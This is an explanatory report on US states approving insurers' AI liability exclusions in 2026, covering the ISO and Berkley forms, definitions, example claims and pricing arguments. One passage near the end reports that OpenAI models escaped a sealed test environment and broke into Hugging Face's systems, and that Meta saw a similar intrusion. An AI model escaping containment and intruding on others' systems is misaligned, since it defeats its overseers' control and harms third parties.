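# US state approval of insurers' AI liability exclusions in 2026

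## How commercial liability insurance works and what was reported in April 2026

An AI exclusion is a term in a business insurance policy under which the insurer does not pay for losses connected with artificial intelligence. The subject reached readers outside the insurance trade in late April 2026, when the technology news site The Information published an exclusive, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. The article reported that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from liability policies that businesses commonly buy. Insurance in the United States falls mainly under state law, and each state's insurance department oversees the wording insurers use there, so the approvals came from individual states over several months.

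### The commercial general liability policy

The requests mainly concerned the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the standard business policy that pays for injury or damage a business causes to others and the cost of defending related lawsuits. Property insurance covers damage to the business's own property, such as a burnt warehouse. Insurers have offered the CGL policy on a standard form since 1940, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025).

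The form has two main liability parts. Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage from an "occurrence", which *Ascend With Argo The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a guide to the form by the insurer Argo Group, describes as an accident. Typical cases are a customer slipping in a showroom or a house fire starting in an appliance the business installed. A warehouse robot crushing a visitor's hand would also lead to a Coverage A claim. Coverage B applies to "personal and advertising injury", a list of named wrongs that don't require physical harm, such as slander, libel and copying a competitor's slogan in an advertisement. A chatbot's false statement about a named person would lead to a claim under this part. A third part, Coverage C, pays medical bills for people hurt on the premises and matters little here.

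Under Coverages A and B, the insurer promises to pay damages up to a limit and to provide a defense. The policy of DAN Risk Retention Group (2026), which insures diving businesses, has the usual wording. The insurer has the "right and duty to defend the Insured against any Suit" seeking covered damages, but no such duty where the insurance does not apply. A business whose insurer successfully relies on an exclusion may therefore have to fund its own defense, even in a lawsuit that it wins.

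An exclusion is a policy term that removes a kind of loss from coverage. The standard form already contains many. *Commercial general liability insurance*, a Texas Department of Insurance guide for business owners, gives the example of a new garage whose roof collapses onto the homeowner's car. The builder's policy may pay for the car but not for the roof, because the roof is the builder's own work.

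Insurers can also change a policy's terms with an endorsement, a form attached to the policy. An endorsement can widen or narrow coverage. For example, a business can pay extra to add coverage for the cost of recalling a faulty product, which the standard policy leaves out. Most CGL policies exclude pollution with some exceptions, and a "total" pollution exclusion removes those exceptions. The Texas department suggests that a business with a serious pollution risk consider accepting the total exclusion and buying a separate pollution policy.

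Until recently CGL policies had no equivalent term for AI. If an AI-guided forklift hit a visitor, the insurer would consider the injury and the accident, and the use of AI would not matter unless some other exclusion applied. Insurers call this silent coverage because the policy neither grants nor excludes the risk by name. Affirmative coverage expressly insures a named risk. Because nothing specifically excluded AI before, adding an AI exclusion will generally reduce coverage, as the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025) concluded in its analysis of the new forms.

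A CGL policy usually runs for a year, and insurers ordinarily introduce new terms at renewal. An AI exclusion may appear as one line in a list of a dozen or more forms, identified by a code number and a short title. It does not normally affect coverage for earlier injuries, because most CGL policies work on an "occurrence" basis, so the policy in force when an injury happens applies to it, no matter when the claim is made. An injury in 2025 therefore falls under the 2025 policy, even if the injured person sues after the business has renewed with an AI exclusion.

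Excess liability insurance pays covered losses above a CGL policy's limit. An umbrella policy does the same above both CGL and automobile policies, and it can also cover some losses that those policies leave out, unless it excludes them too. A business with an AI exclusion in its CGL policy therefore has to read its umbrella policy as well, since the two may differ.

Other kinds of liability have policies of their own:

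- Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers a company's leaders, and often the company, when investors or others sue over how they managed it.
- Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims by clients who lost money through mistakes in professional services or advice.
- Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches, hacking and network failures, including some of the business's own costs.

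An exclusion in a CGL policy applies only to that policy. Insurers have to change other policies separately, and some have begun to do so. Berkley has introduced AI exclusions for D&O and E&O policies, according to *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, an article in the payments and technology news outlet PYMNTS.

### Who writes the forms and who reviews them

Most insurers base their CGL policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. ISO writes policy forms and the rules for using them, estimates the "loss costs" on which insurers base their prices, and files all of these with the states. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports about 1,998 filings in that year and more than 783 policy forms that ISO revised or introduced. The AI endorsements were a small part of this output, alongside new exclusions for human trafficking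 and for assault and battery. Insurers had asked for the AI endorsements, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* in Independent Agent, a magazine for insurance agents.

PYMNTS cited an estimate that ISO forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies. The estimate does not measure how many policies carry an AI exclusion, because an insurer can use an ISO policy without the optional endorsements or attach an AI exclusion it wrote itself.

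How closely a state reviews such wording depends on the kind of insurer. Admitted insurers hold a license in the state and must follow its filing rules. In Texas, the insurance department regulates their forms and prices, and if one fails, a guaranty association pays policyholders' claims up to $300,000 each. Surplus lines insurers cover harder risks that licensed companies have declined. A Texas agent must make a diligent effort to find a licensed insurer before using a surplus lines insurer. Surplus lines insurers do not have to file their forms with the Texas department, which warns that those forms may be more restrictive, and no guaranty association pays their customers' claims if they fail. Risk retention groups, through which businesses of the same kind insure each other, are also exempt from form regulation in Texas.

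These insurers can add an AI exclusion without asking a state for permission. A tally of state approvals will therefore miss them.

### From a filed form to a denied claim

News about AI exclusions easily conflates four separate events: an insurer files a form with a state, the state approves it, the insurer attaches it to a particular policy, and the insurer relies on it to deny a claim. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*, an article for small business owners, gives an example that can be traced through all four. A five-person marketing shop uses an AI writing tool to draft a client's advertising copy, and a competitor sues, alleging that the copy infringes its slogan.

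Suppose the shop's insurer files an exclusion for generative AI under Coverage B in September 2025, and the state approves the form in November. The insurer now has permission to use the exclusion, but the shop still has the coverage it bought. The shop might keep that coverage for years, since the insurer can leave the form unused or use it only for software companies.

In this case an underwriter attaches the form when the shop renews on March 1, 2026. The shop has less insurance from that day, even if the owner never reads the form. The advertisement runs in May and the competitor sues in June. The insurer compares the complaint with the policy, concludes that the alleged injury arose out of generative AI, and refuses to defend the shop or pay. The owner can still contest the denial, and a court may read the exclusion more narrowly than the insurer did.

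Some states require approval before an insurer may use a form, while others let the insurer use it after filing unless the state objects. A surplus lines insurer could attach the exclusion to the shop's policy without filing it first.

### The sequence from July 2025 to April 2026

ISO moved first, announcing on July 17, 2025 that it was submitting a revision of its general liability forms in all states, with a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), which tracks ISO's announcements, reported that ISO was not yet implementing the filing and that the filing still needed approval in California. A companion revision for umbrella policies followed on July 28, with the same proposed effective date (PropertyCasualty360, 2025).

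By October the publication had printed the text of three new general liability endorsements on generative AI, meaning systems that create content or responses. One excludes losses "arising out of" such systems from both Coverage A and Coverage B, and another excludes them only from Coverage B. The third is for a separate policy that covers products and completed work.

Among individual insurers, Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers began filing in the fall of 2025, according to valley.town's *AI 면책 조항 신청의 80% 이상이 승인됨* (2026), a Korean newsletter item whose title means "more than 80% of AI exclusion requests approved". The Financial Times reported on November 23, 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from businesses' use of AI tools such as chatbots and agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About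 Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Approval was still pending then, according to Recamara's *Major insurers seek approval to limit liability for AI-related claims*, a trade summary of the same report. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions for the time being, which suggests that an insurer can file an exclusion well before deciding to use it.

ISO's endorsements became available on January 1, 2026. PYMNTS reports that the earliest of the insurers' exclusions also "began taking effect" that month. An insurer may start attaching a form on its effective date, but a business that had renewed in December 2025 would normally have kept its old terms for most of 2026.

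The Information published its report next. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the report to April 23, and the Korean newsletter dates the coverage to April 22 and 23. The original article is behind a paywall, and most of what circulates about it is secondhand.

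PYMNTS, which gives the fullest account, reported that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had sought state approval to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most. The Information also reported that Munich Re and startups including Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker were offering separate AI liability policies as a replacement, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand.

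PYMNTS and CSIS differ on whose requests make up the 80%. PYMNTS ties the figure to the three insurers it names, whereas CSIS attributes the requests to "subsidiaries of large insurers". Groups of this size sell insurance through many separately licensed companies, so approval for one subsidiary does not necessarily extend to the rest of the group. Either way, the figure covers approvals, not the number of policies that carry an exclusion or claims that insurers have denied. CSIS reads the approvals as a sign that large insurers are "securing the option" to remove AI from their standard policies.

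These accounts do not support the claim that Florida and Connecticut were "among the first" states to approve the exclusions. PYMNTS and the Korean newsletter both report which states had the most approvals, and both include Maryland. A state can rank high on that measure because it acted early, received more requests, or refused fewer of them. Establishing the order in which states acted would require the dates on the filings.

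The source of the numbers is less well documented. According to the Korean newsletter, Wolfe Research, a firm that analyzes companies for investors, examined thousands of regulatory filings, and this work confirmed the press reports. Neither PYMNTS nor CSIS mentions Wolfe Research when it gives the 80% figure. The attribution is plausible, since insurers' filings are largely public and investment analysts read them, but it rests on a secondhand account that describes neither the sample nor the method.

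Insurers kept filing after April. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 22, 2026) reported that Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, had seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use ISO's three endorsements. Verisk also planned to file an optional generative AI exclusion in the second half of 2026 for its businessowners policy, a package of property and liability insurance for smaller firms.

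## What the exclusion endorsements remove from coverage

How much coverage a business loses depends on which exclusion its insurer attaches. ISO's exclusions for general liability policies apply only to generative AI. An exclusion from the insurer WR Berkley applies to almost any kind of AI, but it is used in other types of policies, such as those that protect directors and officers.

### The three ISO general liability forms

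In the ISO form number CG 40 47 01 26, CG stands for general liability, 40 47 identifies the form, and 01 26 is the edition date, January 2026. CG 40 47 is the broadest of the three AI exclusions because it changes both main parts of the CGL policy.

CG 40 47, as PropertyCasualty360 printed it, has three paragraphs. Paragraph A adds an exclusion to Coverage A, so the insurance no longer applies to bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Paragraph B does the same for personal and advertising injury under Coverage B. Paragraph C defines generative AI.

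The exclusion also removes the insurer's duty to defend a business in a suit that falls wholly within it, although the form does not mention that duty.

The exclusion is broad partly because it is brief. It does not specify who must have used the AI, how large a part the AI must have played, or whether it matters that a person checked the result. ISO wrote other exclusions in the same revision in much more detail. For example, the assault or battery exclusion applies to an assault "committed by anyone" and lists negligent hiring, training and supervision among the excluded acts. The AI exclusion relies only on the phrase "arising out of", which many courts read broadly.

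Commentators tend to describe CG 40 47 using words it does not contain. *What construction companies should know*, from the insurance broker Gallagher, describes it as removing coverage for certain losses from the "use" of generative AI. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias, refers to claims arising from generative AI "outputs". The exclusion requires a connection to the generative AI system, so an insurer could try to apply it to a claim about how a company trained a model, even if no customer had used the model.

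A business could also lose coverage because of someone else's AI. Suppose a restaurant buys a fryer whose manufacturer used a chatbot to write the manual. The manual gives the wrong oil temperature, and a customer is burned. The restaurant has never used generative AI, but nothing in CG 40 47 exempts it from the exclusion. Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, noticed the same problem across the AI exclusions it reviewed in early 2026. Its presenters said the definitions do not distinguish a business's internal tools from third-party services, and predicted a "broad sweep" when claims arrive, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents.

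The narrower form, CG 40 48 (ISO's *Exclusion*, 2025), applies only to Coverage B. It would apply if a furniture maker's chatbot wrote an advertisement falsely claiming that a rival's bookcases collapse, but not if the chatbot wrote bad assembly instructions and a bookcase fell on a customer.

CG 35 08, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to the separate Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part. That coverage part insures only bodily injury and property damage, so the form has no paragraph on advertising injury.

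The title of that coverage part can mislead contractors. CG 35 08 matters to a business that bought its products and completed operations coverage separately. An ordinary CGL policy already includes this coverage within Coverage A, and CG 35 08 does not modify the CGL policy, so a contractor with an ordinary policy would lose protection for finished work through CG 40 47. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes CG 35 08 as targeting the coverage a contractor relies on after a job closes, but that description does not fit such a contractor.

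All three of ISO's generative AI exclusions are optional. According to AIG's *Commercial Package Policy* (2026), the release notes for its policy software, the software automatically attaches ISO's new war exclusion to CGL policies in Oregon from June 1, 2026. Staff have to select the AI exclusions from a list of optional provisions, and the notes don't show whether they have done so for any policy.

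### Which systems meet ISO's definition

All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that developers have trained on data and that has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition includes a non-exhaustive list of examples: text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk told Independent Agent that it based the wording on definitions from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate.

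Chatbots, image generators, coding assistants and voice-cloning tools clearly meet this definition. Software that follows fixed rules does not, because it isn't trained on data. The exclusion therefore doesn't apply to a spreadsheet that multiplies floor area by a price per square foot, even if its answer is badly wrong.

It is harder to tell whether systems that learn from data but only classify, predict or steer count as generative AI. Examples are a credit-scoring model, a sales forecast and a camera that sorts good parts from bad. Independent Agent distinguishes "regular" AI, which processes data and makes decisions, from generative AI, which creates new content. These systems are not generative under that distinction.

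ISO's wording is less clear because it includes "responses" as well as content and does not define "responses". An insurer could argue that a camera system responds to a picture of a cracked part when it labels the part "defective". The argument looks weak, since every example in the definition is a kind of content and the defined term is "generative". If any output counted as a response, the definition would include nearly every trained model, and the word "generative" would have no effect.

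The more practical difficulty is that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the business uses it. Many current AI models can interpret pictures and write text. A factory might use such a model only to sort parts into "pass" and "fail", but the model could still create content. A purpose-built classifier doing the same job would probably fall outside the definition. The factory's coverage could then depend on which kind of model its supplier installed, and could change during a policy year if the supplier replaced one with the other.

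A business may not know that an exclusion has removed some of its coverage. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether a policyholder, or even its insurer, can know which of the policyholder's automated systems fit a policy's definition of AI. Its examples include chatbots, client portals and software that completes documents. The question applies most strongly to exclusions that cover all AI, but it also arises under ISO's narrower definition.

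### ISO forms for other policies

Rosanes, citing the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, reports that ISO published six standard forms in July 2025. The article describes only the three general liability forms. The other three are probably for umbrella and excess policies, though the evidence is indirect.

Verisk reported that new endorsements on subjects including generative AI were filed in several lines of business in 2025. It listed an update to its commercial umbrella endorsements next to the equivalent general liability update, and said it based the umbrella changes partly on the general liability ones. ISO's umbrella filing of July 28, 2025 fits that timing, but PropertyCasualty360's summary of it does not mention AI.

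The missing forms are less likely to belong to the businessowners policy, because Verisk was still planning its exclusions for that policy and for farm policies in 2026. But Trades Coverage found generative AI exclusions in filings for businessowners policies, which suggests that some insurers wrote or adapted a form without waiting for ISO.

The umbrella exclusions could matter as much as the general liability ones. The Big "I" reported Insuraviews' finding that insurers had filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions under umbrella and excess lines. Suppose a business has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and no AI exclusion, and an umbrella policy with one. If a court orders the business to pay $3 million for an injury caused by a chatbot's advice, the CGL insurer pays $1 million and the business owes the other $2 million, because the umbrella policy excludes the claim.

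### What Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers filed

Published accounts of the approvals do not reproduce the forms that Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers filed. PYMNTS describes requests to exclude AI-related damages, which could have used CG 40 47, the insurers' own wording, or a mix of both.

Insuraviews analyzed over 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. The Big "I" lists Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, Liberty Mutual, Great American and CNA among the top filers in these data. The list appears in a passage about generative AI, but it may rank insurers by all their filings, since the data also include exclusions for pollution, war and human trafficking.

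Insuraviews' presenters believed that the AI exclusions were based largely on ISO's recent language. At least some of the Berkshire and Travelers forms therefore probably follow ISO, but an industry-wide pattern doesn't establish what either company filed.

A policyholder can tell whether an exclusion uses ISO's wording or the insurer's own by looking at the form. An unaltered ISO form has an ISO number and a copyright line naming Insurance Services Office, Inc. An insurer's own form normally has the insurer's numbering. The Big "I" advises agents never to assume that wording is standard without checking the number and edition date.

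### Berkley's absolute exclusion

The most widely quoted AI exclusion, form PC 51380, belongs to WR Berkley, a commercial insurance group, not to Berkshire Hathaway. The two names are easy to confuse, especially since both companies appear in reports about AI exclusions. Attributing the form's wording to Berkshire misrepresents what Berkshire asked regulators to approve.

Berkley's exclusion, form PC 51380, names directors and officers (D&O), employment practices liability (EPL) and fiduciary liability coverage. It doesn't modify a commercial general liability (CGL) policy. EPL insurance covers claims by workers and job applicants, and fiduciary liability insurance protects people who manage employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes the exclusion as intended for D&O, errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability insurance,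 and other commentators repeat that list. Because the list omits EPL, an employer relying on it could overlook the exclusion's effect on coverage for claims about AI used in hiring.

The exclusion applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI in several ways. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent policyholders, groups them under four headings:

- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI
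- statements, disclosures or representations about AI
- alleged violations of laws that regulate AI or AI disclosures
- demands or regulatory requirements to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks

The first heading covers use "by any person or entity", according to Independent Agent, so the AI need not belong to the policyholder. Insurance Journal adds that the exclusion applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI, and to claims about the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. A board could lose coverage for a lawsuit alleging that it should have had a policy on chatbots.

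Under its second heading, Berkley's form excludes some claims that ISO's does not. Suppose investors sue a company for advertising its software as "AI-powered" when it contained no AI. ISO's exclusion would not apply because it requires a loss arising out of a generative AI system, but Berkley's would because the lawsuit concerns a statement about AI.

Berkley's definition of AI is also broader, covering "any machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* describes a similar definition from one insurer, which lists predictions, content and decisions as outputs, and notes that it can include tools businesses have used for years. A fraud filter or a sales forecasting tool might qualify. Berkley's definition does not require the system to create content, so it avoids the difficulty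 over "responses" in ISO's form.

### Other insurers' wordings

Insurers that write their own exclusions must first decide whether to exclude AI in general or only generative AI. *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025) found that commercial liability insurers were considering both options.

Some of the generative AI exclusions name products. ProgramBusiness describes forms that apply to systems producing text, images, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts, and that may refer to ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney or DALL-E. Product names make the exclusion easier for a business owner to understand, but they go out of date quickly, as Bard did when Google renamed it Gemini in February 2024. An outdated name does little harm if the names are only examples, but an exclusion limited to the listed products would not apply to any released later.

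The reference to user prompts may matter more, because ISO's definition does not require a prompt. A system that writes and publishes product descriptions without an employee prompting it would meet ISO's definition but might fall outside a definition limited to content that users request.

The Big "I" reported that other insurers have made the definition more specific by listing large language models, image generators and autonomous agents. It describes a standard chatbot as an informational tool and an autonomous agent as closer to a digital employee with broad access to a company's systems. Most agents run on a language model, so ISO's definition would usually include them anyway. Naming agents makes it harder for a policyholder to argue that one that moves money or orders parts is acting rather than creating content.

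One of Insuraviews' presenters thought such language could amount to "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". That warning is fair for an absolute AI exclusion attached to a CGL policy, but it overstates the effect of wording limited to generative AI, which would leave losses from most scoring, sorting and steering systems covered. The Big "I" reported that the definitions it reviewed generally align with ISO's, though some insurers add their own examples.

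### Four claims under each wording

The table below applies the ISO forms and Berkley's exclusion to four claims. The second column shows how an ordinary CGL policy without an AI exclusion would treat each claim, assuming no other term removes coverage. The answers are based on the text of the forms, and courts may reach different ones.

| Claim | CGL policy with no AI exclusion | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 | CG 35 08, on a separate products policy | Berkley's PC 51380 |
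|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written advertising defames a rival | Covered under Coverage B | Excluded | Excluded | No effect: the policy does not insure defamation | No effect on the CGL policy |
| A contractor's generative AI estimate leads to property damage | Covered for damage to other people's property, but not for the contractor's own faulty work | Excluded if the damage arose out of the AI estimate | Still covered | Excluded if the damage occurs after the work is finished | No effect on the CGL policy |
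| A hiring algorithm discriminates against applicants | Not covered | No change | No change | No change | Excluded from EPL insurance |
| A non-generative vision system passes defective parts, which injure a customer | Covered for the injury, but not for replacing the parts | Probably still covered | Still covered | Probably still covered | No effect on the CGL policy, but excludes a related investor lawsuit from D&O insurance |

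The simplest case is a libel claim over advertising, which Coverage B normally covers. Both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 remove that coverage when the libel arises out of generative AI. The standard policy already excludes statements that the business knew to be false, but a business that publishes a chatbot's false statement usually doesn't know it is false, so it would normally have had coverage before the AI exclusion.

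Suppose a contractor's AI tool underestimates the number of posts a deck needs, and the deck collapses onto a neighbor's car. An ordinary commercial general liability (CGL) policy may pay for the car. If the tool had instead priced the job too low, the contractor would have lost money on it, a loss that an ordinary CGL policy does not cover.

CG 40 47 could remove coverage for the damage to the car even if the contractor used AI for only one part of the job. Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that the exclusion could apply where an AI-assisted estimate or design decision contributes to a later claim. But using AI somewhere on a project does not by itself remove coverage for the whole project. If the contractor used AI only to price the deck, and a worker then dropped a ladder on the car, the estimate would have nothing to do with the damage.

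Such tools are already common in construction. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. Cost estimating was the most common use, at 24%, followed by bid management at 22%.

The hiring claim resembles Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit filed in federal court in California in February 2023. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's AI-powered software screens out applicants who are African American, disabled or over 40. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) describe the case in their guide to insurance for AI risks and place such claims under EPL insurance. Rejecting a job applicant does not ordinarily cause bodily injury or property damage, and discrimination is not one of the wrongs listed in Coverage B. An employer with CG 40 47 on its CGL policy therefore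 loses no coverage for this kind of claim, but one with PC 51380 on its EPL policy could lose its main source of coverage.

By contrast, if the vision system passes a cracked brake part and a driver is hurt, the claim falls under Coverage A. ISO's exclusions probably don't apply, because the system only sorts images. Berkley's definition would include the system, but PC 51380 isn't part of the CGL policy. The manufacturer would lose its coverage for the driver's injury only if its CGL insurer used a similarly broad definition.

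Many AI lawsuits so far fall outside the standard CGL policy. In a Gallagher study of AI-related lawsuits, reported by Insurance Journal, patent infringement made up 11.9% of cases and copyright infringement 11.2%. The standard policy excludes patent claims and generally covers copyright infringement only when it occurs in an advertisement. Insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told the publication that discrimination and securities claims are also among the main kinds of AI litigation. Those claims fall under EPL and D&O insurance. For companies that face such lawsuits, an exclusion like Berkley's removes more coverage than ISO's forms do.

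CG 40 47 would exclude some bodily injury claims that Coverage A would ordinarily cover. Independent Agent describes one such claim, a lawsuit by parents who allege that information from a generative AI chatbot contributed to their child's suicide.

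## The insurers' case for excluding AI

Insurers say they exclude AI mainly because they have too few past losses to set a price and because a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. They also argue that an optional exclusion can help a business get insurance, because an underwriter who can leave AI out of a policy may accept a customer they would otherwise refuse.

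AIG made this case briefly in a filing with the Illinois insurance regulator. The company called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said the possibility of events leading to claims would "likely increase over time", PYMNTS reported. This forecast is consistent with AIG's statement that it had no plans to use the exclusion yet.

Bragg and Scoblete of Verisk had raised similar concerns earlier in *Assessing the Liability Risks of Generative AI*, a slide presentation that relies largely on sources from 2023. They listed the technology's many uses, its unknown flaws and a possible "systemic liability risk". The reasoning therefore seems to predate most of the lawsuits that insurers now cite to support it.

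### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers price a CGL policy mainly from past claims. Roofers pay more than bookshops because roofers' claims have cost more, and within each trade the premium usually rises with payroll or sales. A roofer who starts planning jobs with a chatbot will generally pay the same premium as before, even if the chatbot makes accidents more likely.

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's exclusions, described insurance as "an exchange of a carrier picking up the exposure in exchange for premium" in an interview that the trade publication Carrier Management ran in July 2026. By this reasoning, a business that loses AI coverage isn't owed a lower premium, because it never paid for that coverage.

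The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla supported Lam's premise in a report that Carrier Management (2026) summarized in February. They found that CGL insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, so the gap between the coverage they intend to sell and what their policies provide is probably growing. A July report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was unpriced silent coverage, according to CSIS. Both Armilla and the Underwriting Company sell AI insurance, so they stand to gain customers if standard policies exclude AI.

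An insurer that thinks its premiums are too low can usually raise them. At Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting on May 2, 2026, chief executive Greg Abel said the company's car insurer, GEICO, had decided four or five years earlier that it was charging too little for the risk, and then raised premiums for certain classes of drivers (transcript of *Berkshire's 2026 annual shareholder meeting*, 2026). He said Berkshire's insurers write less business where they can't get an adequate price. Abel was describing Berkshire's insurance operations in general, not its AI filings. GEICO could sort drivers into classes because it had decades of accident records, but no insurer has comparable records for businesses that use AI.

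The size of a typical AI loss is also hard to estimate. CSIS lists four cases:

- Air Canada owed a customer 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave false information.
- The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used a deepfake of its executives.
- Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI Overviews feature.
- Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

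The amounts span six orders of magnitude, but the list overstates the difficulty for CGL insurers. Air Canada's loss was a refund, Arup's was a theft, and Anthropic's case concerned pirated books it had used for training. Only the defamation claim is of a kind that Coverage B insures. The plaintiff in that case is seeking $110 million, but no one has paid it.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. They include whether losses occur at random, how large the worst loss could be, and how much the customer knows that the insurer doesn't. By CSIS's count, generative AI failed three criteria, raised some difficulty on five and passed one. The association called such ratings "inherently subjective".

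Insurers often don't know which AI tools their customers use. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants. According to CSIS, the survey found that insurers collected little data on AI use when underwriting, and that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". An executive at Gallagher Re, the reinsurance arm of the broker Gallagher, asked in The Royal Gazette whether insurers should estimate the risk from lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Gallagher Re has since called for testing under realistic and hostile conditions, repeated as developers update their models, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

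This lack of information leads to adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to have losses are the most eager to buy insurance. The Geneva Association's survey of businesses found some sign of this, as those that had suffered severe generative AI failures showed more demand for coverage. A premium based on the average business would then be too low to cover the buyers' losses. But adverse selection is a more serious problem for separate AI policies than for CGL policies, because careful and careless businesses alike buy CGL policies for other reasons.

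The Geneva Association expects that, in the medium term, generative AI will cause enough losses for insurers to estimate how often they happen. It considers traditional AI, which predicts or classifies, relatively insurable because its risks are more predictable. This view of traditional AI supports ISO's decision to exclude only generative AI and weakens the case for an absolute AI exclusion.

### How one fault could lead to thousands of claims

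Insurers would still face the danger of a correlated loss, in which many claims arise from one cause, even if they had more data. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent. Kalinich said it could not absorb a fault at an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once.

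A simple example shows why the second case is worse. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects 100 claims costing $100 million, or $10,000 per policy. The standard deviation measures how far the actual cost tends to stray from that figure:

Standard deviation = L × √[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)]

N is the number of policies, p is the chance of a claim on each, L is the size of a claim, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between claims on any two policies. The correlation is 0 if claims are independent and 1 if either every policy has a claim or none does.

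If claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so a year three standard deviations worse than expected costs only $130 million. If the correlation between claims is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $315 million, more than three times the expected loss. At that correlation, when one policy has a claim, the chance of a claim on any other policy rises from 1% to about 11%.

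Selling more policies doesn't eliminate the risk from correlated losses. With a million independent policies, the standard deviation of total losses falls to 1% of expected losses, but with a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it never falls below about 315%, however many the insurer sells.

A correlation of 0.1 could come from a shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Claims would total about $68 million in a year without the fault and about $3.2 billion in a year with it, when almost a third of the policies would have a claim. An insurer that collected $100 million a year would look very profitable until the fault occurred. It might not see the risk in its loss history, since there is an 82% chance that the fault would not occur in 20 years.

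With the shared fault, the insurer would need about $3.1 billion of capital, on top of that year's premiums, to pay claims in the bad year. If investors want a return of 8% a year, this capital costs $250 million annually, or $25,000 per policy. With independent claims, $30 million of capital would cover a year three standard deviations worse than expected, and the same return would add only $240 per policy. Before expenses, the insurer would have to charge about $35,000 per policy with the shared fault and $10,240 with independent claims, even though the average loss is the same.

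The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the true figure for injuries and property damage may be much lower, since a restaurant and a roofer can use the same model for unrelated tasks. But even a correlation of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation from $10 million to $33 million.

Gallagher Re thinks such a shared fault is possible because many businesses rely on a few model providers. A critical flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Insurers can limit hurricane losses by selling policies in different regions, but a flawed model could cause losses in every region and industry.

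Some examples of mass AI losses do not involve this kind of correlation. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, causing thousands of identical claims. If one manufacturer made all the goods, its policy limit caps what its insurer pays in damages. An insurer has no similar cap on its total losses when thousands of its policyholders are at fault. ISO's exclusions would probably not apply to this kind of vision system anyway.

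CSIS concluded that none of the AI escapes in the summer of 2026 caused substantial real-world harm. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Meta reported a similar intrusion in August. CSIS's example of a single fault that hit many companies is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which involved conventional software. On July 10, 11 days before OpenAI's disclosure, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, so it had not waited for a large loss.

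### What lawsuits and paid losses show

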